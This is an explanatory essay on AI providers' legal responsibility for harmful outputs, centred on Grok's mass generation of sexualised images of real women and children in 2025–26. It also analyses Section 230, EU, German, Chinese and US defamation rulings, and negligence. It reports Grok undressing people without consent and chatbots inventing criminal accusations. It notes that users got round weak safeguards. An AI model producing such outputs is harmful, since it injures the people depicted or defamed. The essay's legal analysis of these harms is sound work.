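# Whether governments can require AI providers to control their models' harmful outputs, and what "control" should mean

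## Background: the Grok images and the parties involved

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. What it produces is called an output, and the company that develops the model and offers it under its own name is the provider. Most outputs are harmless, but a few break the law or hurt someone, such as a fake nude of a classmate, a false accusation against a real person, or advice that leaves a suicidal user worse off. At the turn of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to produce enormous numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and children in public view. This made it a pressing question whether governments can make providers prevent harmful outputs, and how much prevention they can demand.

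Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok in November 2023. Since March 2025, xAI and X Corp., which runs X, have been sister companies under one holding company, and in February 2026 the rocket maker SpaceX became the group's parent. xAI has since changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) records the products and dates in detail and presents the findings of an investigation under Canada's federal privacy law for businesses. It describes three ways to access Grok, only one of which publishes its results automatically.

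| Way of reaching Grok | Who runs it | Who can see the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok on X, a chatbot inside the network | X Corp. | The user, and anyone the user sends a link |
| The @Grok account on X | xAI | Anyone who can see the thread |
| The standalone Grok app and website | xAI | The user, and anyone the user sends a link |

### December 2025 to mid-January 2026

Users could ask the @Grok account to generate pictures from March 2025, and to edit existing photographs from about a month later. In July 2025 xAI installed a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. Clicking it took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and then download it or post it to X. Users could also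 reply to someone's post, tag @Grok and type what they wanted changed, and the account would post the edited picture publicly in the same thread.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that users very often asked Grok to take off a woman's or a child's clothes, put her in a bikini or pose her sexually. Users rarely made these requests under their own posts. For *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies users summoned Grok under somebody else's post. That figure covers all requests, perhaps only a quarter of which were for images, but it is consistent with the complaints. Conger and colleagues quote a post that one woman wrote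 to the account on 5 January: "I didn't give you my permission."

X Corp. and xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that they became aware of the problem on 28 December. The same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the nine days from then to 8 January, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) cites a count by Reuters journalists of 102 attempts to put people in bikinis during a ten-minute period on 2 January.

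It is hard to say how much the button contributed. News reports linked the surge in images to it, and it let users edit a stranger's photograph with one click. But the public images came from an account that had been taking editing requests since the spring, and the steepest rise came a week after the button was introduced, at the time of Musk's post. It seems likely that the capability already existed and that convenience and publicity led more people to use it.

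The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group. From a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or around 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to depict children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised. Conger and colleagues separately made a deliberately conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women alone.

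These estimates are large, but they don't measure how many images were illegal. CCDH classed an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That definition doesn't depend on consent, so it would include Musk's picture of himself. The 23,000 images in the smaller group may not all meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), although *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) uses that term for all of them. The estimates cover only what Grok posted on X, so they leave out images people made privately in the app.

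Authorities reacted within days, using the laws they already had. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January as "manifestly illegal" and alerted the media regulator, and the Indian government gave X 72 hours to report on corrective measures. Indonesia and Malaysia announced temporary bans on Grok over the weekend of 10 and 11 January. The British online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the investigation as open in October. TechSpot reported that Australia and Brazil were also looking into the matter. Canada's Privacy Commissioner followed on 15 January, and the European Commission on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

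Meanwhile, the company was restricting the feature. On 8 January it limited image generation through @Grok to paid subscribers (Nolan, 2026). On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paid subscribers. DW reported that X was also blocking some image generation by location. xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that it applied the same measures to the standalone app and website that day. On 22 January Conger and colleagues wrote that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

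### The company's account

X and xAI have maintained from the start that the wrongdoers were the users. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone making illegal content with Grok would suffer "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content." Musk was answering a post which, according to VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users*, compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for bad writing. X's safety team published nearly the same sentence that day and promised to remove illegal content, suspend accounts and work with the police. It offered no apology for how Grok functioned, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out. (The @Grok account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards," but the model normally writes that account's posts, so it is unclear how far the line represented xAI.)

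The company's position had hardly changed by November 2026, when Virginia and Oregon sued. In a statement reported by Rankin (2026) in the Associated Press article *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, the company called sexual content involving minors abhorrent, said it had promptly tightened protections once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and urged that those people "be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law." It had acted on this to some degree by then, bringing at least three federal lawsuits of its own against users, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026).

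Both companies told the Canadian Commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. A user did choose each photograph and type each request, and in many places that person committed an offence. The Commissioner did not accept this argument as a complete answer, because the companies built, hosted and commercially offered the tool.

The companies also told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had purposely got around Grok's safeguards, meaning the technical and organisational measures that are supposed to prevent, detect or correct harmful outputs. Some users surely did, but it seems doubtful that this accounts for all the images. The article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically blocked requests for nudity but allowed requests to show the subjects of photographs in revealing clothes. If so, a user who asked for a stranger in a bikini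 had no safeguard to get around. Bouchaud also found that Grok fulfilled requests whose wording made their sexual or extremist purpose plain, and took the extremist ones as a sign of insufficient filtering. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, goes much further, alleging in a lawsuit that for these companies weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature." The court has not yet made a finding on that allegation.

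### How a request becomes an output

Knowing roughly how an image system works helps in judging the pen comparison. A user sends words and perhaps a photograph to computers that the provider runs or rents. Software there adds the provider's standing instructions and may screen the request. xAI says it uses classifiers, programs that sort material into categories, on both requests and finished outputs. A language model then interprets the words, and an image model generates a new picture to fit the words and any photograph. The image model has learned from a vast number of earlier pictures what things tend to look like, so if the request calls for a part of the body that the photograph doesn't show, it invents a plausible one. The system may run a final check before delivering the picture or, in the case of @Grok, publishing it.

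Unlike Grok's provider, a noticeboard's owner supplies only the space. Whoever pins up a picture has made it or found it elsewhere, and the owner may learn of it days later. A camera records what is in front of it, and the manufacturer of a camera or a pen has no part in how it is used after the sale. The woman in the edited photograph never posed in the clothes that Grok gave her. The provider's system composed that part of the image on machines the provider controls, after applying the provider's rules about which requests to fulfil. Still, the comparison correctly reflects the user's role, since none of these pictures would exist if a user hadn't asked for it and chosen the victim.

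### The parties

Several parties stand between the model and the person it harms, and the law can impose duties on any of them. The developer, here xAI, builds the model. An integrator puts the model inside another product, as X Corp. did with Grok on X. EU law has a related term, deployer, for a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A platform, such as X, lets users publish material to one another. The user makes the request. The person depicted, or described if the output is text, has usually not agreed to anything and may not have an account.

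In the Grok case, a single corporate group fills the first three roles, which is convenient for a regulator but makes the case slightly misleading as a general example. When Grok first offered images, in August 2024, the image model belonged to an outside company. xAI also sells other developers access to Grok to use in their own products. A harmful image could therefore come from xAI's model, through an app whose makers never trained a model, and end up on a network that belongs to neither company, and each of the three could blame the others.

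xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that in many ways the @Grok account "is like any other user account on X." If so, xAI would be in the position of both the user who posted the pictures and the developer whose model made them.

### Three classes of harmful output

Some material, most clearly CSAM, is unlawful in itself. In Britain, for instance, sharing it is a crime regardless of any permission from the child. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works against such material, found that people had used Grok's standalone app to generate sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. A provider can look for this material in the output alone, without knowing the circumstances, but someone still has to judge the apparent age of a person who may be 17 or 19. Bouchaud used a vision model for this and found that 2% of 20,000 images showed people who appeared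 to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud then checked that group by hand and identified 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing.

Other material is unlawful because of its context. Sharing a realistic picture of an adult colleague with her clothes removed may be legal if she agreed to it. Without her consent, the picture is non-consensual intimate material, which Ofcom notes is illegal to share in the UK. The picture can be identical in both cases, so checking for consent requires information from outside the image. X Corp. and xAI acknowledged to the Canadian Commissioner that they had no process for checking it.

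Falsehood plays the same part in text. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a local schoolteacher, and it answers that the teacher has a conviction for fraud. That sentence may be accurate public record or it may be defamation, and its wording doesn't show which. The Commissioner observes that language models routinely produce text that sounds plausible but isn't necessarily accurate. This case differs from the Grok images in an important way, because the person who asked about the teacher may have wanted only the truth, and an account based on bad actors is of little use when the user did nothing wrong.

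Other material is lawful but damaging. A chatbot might agree, night after night, with a lonely user who says their family would be better off without them. The effect could be terrible even if no single sentence broke a rule about content.

Which images belong to this class varies by country. Bouchaud found Nazi and Islamic State imagery among Grok's outputs and noted that France and Germany strictly regulate its distribution; other countries are more permissive. Small changes to a picture can also affect whether it belongs. After the January restrictions, Grok largely stopped putting women in bikinis on request, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Whether such an edit counts as an intimate image, or is merely unpleasant for the woman in it, depends on how the local statute defines the term.

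### The questions that follow

The Grok images raised several separate questions, though the public argument in January 2026 tended to treat them as one dispute about whether Musk's companies were to blame. One question is whose output a picture is when a user requested it, xAI's model composed it and an xAI account posted it. Another is whether the provider was at fault. Answering one doesn't settle the others. A company might have taken every reasonable precaution even if the output counts as its own, or might have built the tool carelessly even if the output counts as someone else's.

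Whether a government has the power to intervene is a separate question, especially when the company is foreign or the rule restricts something a court would regard as speech. A government with that power must then specify what it requires. It could require that the forbidden output never appear, or that the provider take adequate measures against it. A careful provider could meet the second requirement and still fail the first.

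Any standard also needs proof that the provider has met it. When the Canadian Commissioner asked how many harmful or non-consensual images the standalone Grok had produced, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to tell.

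## Whether an output belongs to the user or to the provider

Musk's warning that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as people who upload it depends on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The user chose the request.
2. The model only carries the request out.
3. Whoever only carries out another person's instruction is a tool or a host.
4. So the user alone answers for the output.

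The argument that an output belongs to the user is most convincing when the request is explicit. *Breaking down a class action lawsuit filed over Grok undressing controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a South Carolina woman who posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version of her in a revealing bikini, and she became the lead plaintiff in a class action against xAI. Whoever asked for that picture chose the victim and how her clothes should be changed. It is also roughly true that the model carried out the request, although it had to invent the details that the photograph and a few words of instruction didn't specify.

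The first two premises are weaker when the request is vaguer. Suppose a user asks a model to make a friend's holiday photograph look like a magazine cover, and the model returns an image of the friend in her underwear. The user chose the photograph and the style but didn't ask the model to undress the friend, which is the harmful part. If the user then posts the image, the user can be held responsible for that separate act, but it doesn't show that the user requested the image.

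Both premises almost entirely fail in the case of the schoolteacher whose conviction the chatbot invented, because nobody told the chatbot to accuse the teacher. If only users were responsible for outputs, nobody would be responsible for an accusation made in reply to an innocent question.

The third premise is supposed to hold for any request, but it is wrong as a general principle. A forger who works to order is still a forger, and at common law a newspaper can be liable for a reader's letter it chose to print. Pen makers and web hosts usually escape liability because they don't make the material, not because they obey instructions. A model does make the material, although it is closer to a mere tool when it adds almost nothing, such as when it corrects the spelling in a defamatory letter that a user has pasted in.

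The word "alone" also doesn't follow from the premises, because two parties can be responsible for the same thing. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that a man in Wyoming used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of his 11-year-old stepdaughter, and that he picked Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. If both allegations are true, he is clearly guilty, and xAI still has to explain why Grok was less restrictive.

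### Section 230 and material contribution

In American law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider." If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, as Reason explains, the writer is responsible and Meta is not. A company that offers a generative model has this protection only for outputs that come from "another" content provider. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. One piece of content can therefore have several providers, and a service that is one of them loses its protection for that piece.

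Almost every website contributes something to what its users publish, even if it is only a text box, so courts needed a way to tell trivial help from authorship. The usual test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, decided in 2008 by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Roommates.com required people looking for shared housing to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to filter listings, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. The court held that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done that with its compulsory questions and its filter, so it had no immunity for them, but it kept its immunity for an open comments box where users wrote whatever they liked.

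In March 2026, a federal judge in California issued two rulings on the same day, one of which applied the test to generative AI. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) discusses both. In each case, people had lost money after seeing fraudulent advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Meta's services. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The judge found that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and fake their endorsement, and had misused neutral tools to distribute the advertisements.

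The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* alleged that scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that takes an advertiser's message and generates more text and images to promote it. An advertiser who wanted to promise enormous weekly returns, they said, would get back advertisements containing that promise and other language the tool had added. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced this without "inspiration from the scammers," but wrote that "that language is still the creation of Meta." Section 230 therefore did not justify dismissing the case.

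Under that reasoning, the second and third premises fail for a fairly explicit request. The scammers knew what they wanted and the tool gave it to them, yet the judge treated Meta as a possible co-author. On one reading, described on Goldman's blog, Section 230 would still cover material that a model copies verbatim from its index or from the user, but not new material.

xAI might answer with *Suddeth*. There the judge located the core of the illegality in the choice to use the plaintiffs' likenesses, and the person who tags @Grok under a stranger's photograph makes a similar choice. But the scammers in *Suddeth* had finished their advertisements before Meta's algorithms distributed them. Grok makes the picture. *Bouck* seems the closer comparison, particularly because the revealing clothes are both what the model adds and what makes the picture harmful.

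*Bouck* is nonetheless weak authority. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter note that the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, took the allegations as true and made no findings of fact. A company that loses Section 230 immunity has to defend the suit but may still win, and in June the judge dismissed the case. If Meta had helped to write the advertisements, then the plaintiffs were suing over Meta's own false statements in connection with a purchase of securities, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. The theory that had defeated the immunity therefore also defeated the claim, and in July another judge dismissed two similar suits for the same reason.

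Commentators mostly agree with the March ruling. *Can AI Libel You?*, by law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, discusses why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. An analysis in Lawfare similarly distinguishes between AI material made elsewhere that users post on X, which X only hosts, and Grok's own replies, which are harder to defend. Courts have also reached similar results in cases that did not involve generative AI. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), also on Eric Goldman's blog, covers a ruling against LiveRamp, which sold dossiers on people. The court treated LiveRamp as a content provider because it was at least partly responsible for creating the dossiers.

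*The pipe not the posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues, by contrast, that the protections do extend to generative AI platforms. Among other cases, it cites *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as a passive channel for users' posts. The case seems a poor fit because it was about aiding terrorism, not Section 230, and because Twitter's algorithm passed on posts that users had already written.

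AI companies have been slow to use the Section 230 defence. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, had not invoked it in a lawsuit against the company, and one commentator took this as a sign that such companies doubt it would work. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a law to explicitly exclude generative AI from the immunity. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that plaintiffs can sometimes avoid the dispute by suing over how a company designed its system instead of over what it published. Such suits involve negligence and product defects, which raise the separate issue of fault.

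### The European hosting exemption

EU law has a comparable protection. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, exempts a service from liability for information that a user provides and asks it to store. The exemption applies only while the service doesn't know that the information is illegal, and the service must act promptly once it finds out. X fits this description when a user posts a picture they made elsewhere.

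Generated material doesn't fit it well. The user of an image model provides a sentence and perhaps a photograph, and the exemption might cover the storage of those. The picture that comes back is new information, and the provider's system made it. The condition about knowledge is awkward as well. Legislators wrote it for companies that receive material from strangers and can't inspect everything in advance, while a generative provider's system handles each output before any user sees it. (This doesn't mean that anybody at the company knows what the output shows.)

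German courts have ruled against AI providers on two grounds. In September 2025, at the request of the German campaigning organisation Campact, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order barring xAI from repeating a false statement that Campact received taxpayers' money. The @Grok account had made the statement to a user, and the court held that xAI had adopted it as its own by publishing it on its own account. That reasoning readily applies to the pictures @Grok posted in public threads, but less clearly to answers in the private app, which no account publishes.

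The Munich court LG München I (2026) went further in a judgment of 28 May against Google. Two related publishing companies had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates for its search results. When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam." The overview then claimed there were signs of fraudulent practices, listed the supposed methods and advised readers what to do. It also connected the publishers with unrelated companies, and its first listed source was a law firm's warning that never mentioned the publishers.

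Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. It said the links showed readers where each statement came from, and readers knew they had to check. On this view, Google should be held responsible only after someone had alerted it to an obvious violation, the standard Germany's Federal Court of Justice applies to ordinary search engines.

The Munich judges disagreed. The overview had its own wording and structure, and it contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges attributed the statements to Google because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone had influence over its algorithms. They therefore concluded that Google was not acting merely as a host and could not rely on Article 6.

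The judges also explained why the lenient rule for search engines should not extend to summaries. A search engine can't investigate every website it lists, and the web would be almost unusable without search engines. Google can, however, compare its own summary with the pages it is based on, and people can search the web well without summaries. The judges did not think it mattered that careful readers could follow the links. German courts already hold publishers liable for misleading headlines, even if the article corrects them.

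The court also reasoned that the publishers could not sue the websites, because the websites had never made the accusations. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, anyone harmed by a less obvious falsehood would have no remedy. The same would be true if the law blamed the user instead of Google, since the user hadn't made the accusations either.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, remarks that the falsehood was ordinary but the theory of liability was unusual. The publishers obtained only an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law lets a court order anyone who causes such an infringement to stop, whether or not they were at fault. The judges left open whether Google had to check the summary before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained on 2 February. Google has said it will appeal, according to ASIS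 International.

It is unclear how the Munich reasoning would apply when a user explicitly requests the output. The judges relied heavily on the accusations having come only from Google's system, whereas the idea of undressing a particular woman comes from the user. But the picture is as new as the summary was. German law also allows a court to act against several people who contributed to the same infringement, so an order against xAI would not excuse the user.

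The Munich judges also noted that Google was the "provider" of the overviews under the EU's AI Act. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act also recognises downstream providers, which build another company's model into their own system. The outputs of such a system could therefore belong to its maker as well.

### Defamation suits in the United States

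American courts have so far decided AI defamation cases without settling whose words the outputs were. The leading case is *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. The journalist soon found that the answer was false and never published it.

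In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Based on evidence of the warnings ChatGPT had shown the journalist, it concluded that a reasonable reader in those circumstances would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had also failed to show fault. He argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it sometimes made things up, but he offered no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this answer would probably be false. Neither ground for the ruling makes the journalist the author of the answer.

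In July 2026, a Delaware court reached a different result at an earlier stage of a case. As Adams recounts in the opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck is suing over 22 outputs that Google's AI tools produced between August and October 2025. They included claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol and had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says that all 22 outputs are false, and Google does not contend that they are true. He first complained publicly in December 2023, about an earlier Google chatbot, and wrote to Google's legal department twice in the weeks before the first of the 22 outputs.

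Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams refused to dismiss the suit. The Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, including expert evidence, about what the reader saw. The Delaware court had no such record yet, and nobody could tell what warnings Google had shown to whom. Starbuck's letters also mattered because they might prove that people at Google knew about the falsehoods and did nothing.

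The ruling has limited weight because Delaware lets a claim go forward if success is merely conceivable. The judge even accepted, for now, the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, although Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system he called a liar. Google contested damages, publication and fault but did not raise Section 230. It also assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so the judge took no position on whether the claim would ultimately be viable.

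### China's producer rule

China has settled this question by regulation, while American courts have left it open. Article 9 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, gives a company that offers generative AI to the public the responsibility of a producer of online content. A provider in China therefore can't argue that it merely hosts what its users make.

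Chinese courts have continued to look for fault before ordering such a company to pay for a harmful output. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court heard a claim against a website whose image generator produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission from the holder of the rights in China. The site had bought access to another company's model. The court ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan, partly because it had not taken reasonable care. The site had no channel for complaints, did not warn users about infringement and did not clearly label the pictures.

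In a ruling that became widely known in early 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim by a user who had received wrong information about a university campus from a chatbot. The chatbot had insisted that it was right and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court did not treat the offer as a promise by the chatbot's provider. It also declined to apply strict liability for defective products, and found that the provider had warned users and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy.

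So a provider in China can be the legal producer of a false statement and owe nothing for it. In Munich, Google had to stop making a statement even though there was no finding that it had been careless. Attribution seems to decide which company must stop or correct an output, but whether that company must also pay usually depends on fault.

### What terms of service can settle

Providers address the question of ownership in their contracts. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two annotators answered 59 questions about each service's terms, then resolved their disagreements with an adjudicator. All six contracts made the user solely responsible for ensuring that outputs complied with the provider's rules. They also made the user liable for outputs,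 particularly when third parties complained, and no provider accepted liability.

The study did not cover xAI, but its main criticism applies to any hosted model. Users don't choose the training data or the provider's standing instructions, and they can't inspect the filters. A user who gets a prohibited output can only reword the request and, as Pandit and colleagues put it, "hope for the best." None of the contracts included guidance on how to do better. The criticism is strongest for invented facts and for vague requests that lead to prohibited outputs, and much weaker when a user deliberately asks for a picture of an undressed child.

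Such terms let the provider close accounts, and they may let it recover money from a user who broke the rules. But the law limits these terms even between the provider and the user. The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive protects consumers from terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance to their detriment, and Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms they studied are potentially unfair in this sense.

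However, a contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, and the person in the picture often hasn't. KQED reports on a dispute between xAI and four plaintiffs over Grok images. Since November 2024, X has directed its users to sue it in northern Texas, but one of the four is not alleged to be an X user. She says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor, and the pictures were not shared on X. It is hard to see how X's terms could decide where she may sue, let alone whether xAI owes her anything.

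Victims can't easily enforce the terms against the company either. The plaintiffs in *Bouck* argued that Meta's ban on scam advertisements was a promise to keep them off its services. The judge read the ban as a duty on users and found that Meta had promised nothing concrete. xAI's terms forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualising children, but on the same reading those bans give the people depicted no contractual right to xAI's protection.

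xAI is now testing how much its terms are worth against a user. In July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first suit by an AI company against a user over what the company's own system produced. xAI alleges that Harwood worded requests so as to defeat Grok's safeguards. According to Techdirt, it wants the court to apply a clause under which users must cover the company's losses, so that Harwood would pay for the lawsuits that his victims bring against xAI. Such a clause matters most if xAI does owe the victims something. It would not reduce what they could claim from xAI, and xAI could recover only as much as Harwood is able to pay.

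## When a provider is at fault for a harmful output

Whether xAI owes anything to the people in its model's pictures depends mostly on fault, which a claimant can try to prove in several ways. Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself at a wedding. A stranger replies by asking an image model to put her in a transparent bikini, and the provider's system posts a convincing picture in the thread. Her colleagues see it, and she later needs treatment for depression. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, brought a real suit of this kind against xAI in New York in January 2026. Delouya and Gold, in *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*, quote her allegation that Grok "uses AI to undress, humiliate, and sexually exploit victims."

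The woman at the wedding could sue the stranger if she can find him. To hold the provider responsible, she or a public authority would probably rely on one of five grounds.

| Ground | What the claimant has to prove |
| --- | --- |
| Negligence | The provider owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates |
| Design defect | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous, usually because a safer one was feasible, and this caused the harm |
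| Failure to warn | The provider knew or should have known of a risk and gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have prevented the harm |
| Unfair or deceptive practice | The company misled consumers about something that mattered to them, or treated them in a way that the statute counts as unfair |
| Criminal complicity | Someone at the provider helped another person commit a crime, with the state of mind that the criminal law requires |

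The details vary between jurisdictions. Prosecutors normally handle complicity, and public authorities suing over Grok in the United States have mostly relied on the fourth ground.

### Negligence and the user's crime

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. These quantities can't be measured exactly for the wedding picture, but B doesn't look very large. It includes the engineering work and the lawful requests that a filter would wrongly refuse, such as a swimwear shop's. X announced a block on this type of edit three weeks after the "Edit Image" button appeared. American evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using a later fix to prove earlier carelessness, but she may use it if the company disputes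 that the precaution was feasible. Virginia makes a similar point without relying on the later fix. According to AsiaOne, it alleges that most major AI developers had already designed their products to prevent people from making sexualised images.

P is the probability that a reasonable company would have estimated beforehand, so the date of the picture matters. In August 2025, four months before the button, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) requested an investigation into Grok's "spicy" mode for making sexual content, citing federal and state consumer law. New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users had also warned the company. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's press release doesn't date those warnings. X Corp. and xAI say they knew about the problem on 28 December.

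After that, it becomes hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) reports his 16 January demand that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of such images. Other attorneys general asked xAI how it would ensure that Grok could no longer produce them, though the North Carolina Department of Justice acknowledged that the company's first measures appeared to have reduced their number. According to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026), Reuters journalists found in February that Grok still sexualised people after users told it the subjects did not consent. A woman whose picture was made in February therefore has a much easier case than one whose picture was made on Christmas Eve.

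The company can still object that the stranger caused the harm. In law, a later event breaks the chain of causation if it is independent enough of the defendant's carelessness, and the standard example is a deliberate crime. X's safety team took roughly this position on the day Virginia and Oregon sued, writing that the people responsible had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards."

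The usual reply is that a crime doesn't break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The American Law Institute adopted this rule in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable for an attack on a tenant in a hallway because the landlord had reduced security while crime in the building was rising. The attacker's guilt didn't excuse the landlord, since a locked or guarded entrance is meant to keep attackers out. Similarly, a filter that stops a model from undressing people in images is useful only because some users will try to make it do so.

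Courts don't always accept this reply. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained guns a duty of care in how they marketed and distributed handguns. The judges worried about almost unlimited liability and thought the makers were too remote from the criminals and victims. An image provider seems closer to the landlord, because its system receives each request and can refuse it, while a gun maker can't intervene before each shot. The comparison with Beretta would be more persuasive for a user who spent all night defeating a well-built filter than it is for the many bikini requests that apparently met no filter.

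Damage may be the hardest element for the woman to prove. Negligence law developed mainly around physical injury and property damage, and many American states restrict claims for distress alone. Her diagnosis would help, but perhaps not everywhere. In a British suit brought by the MP Jess Asato, the company is arguing that obviously fictitious AI-generated content can't breach anyone's privacy. Even if that is right, a picture that everybody knows is fake can still cause psychological injury.

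### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under this law, a provider couldn't defend itself by saying that Grok made the bikini transparent on its own, without anyone at the company telling it to.

Under AB 316, a provider is not automatically liable and can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to someone else's fault. The provider of the wedding picture, for example, could blame the stranger. The law matters more if the user asked for nothing harmful, as with the chatbot that invents a conviction for a schoolteacher, because then the company has nobody else to blame. The teacher would still have to prove fault. OpenAI won *Walters* partly because the radio host had no evidence of fault, and a law like AB 316 would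 not have changed that.

Blaming the stranger can also save the provider money. Suppose a California jury awards the woman $20,000 for treatment and $100,000 for distress, and finds the stranger 75% responsible and a negligent provider 25%. California law makes the provider liable for all of the treatment costs but only its share of the distress damages, so it would owe $45,000. If the stranger has no money, the woman cannot collect the other $75,000.

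### Design defects and warnings

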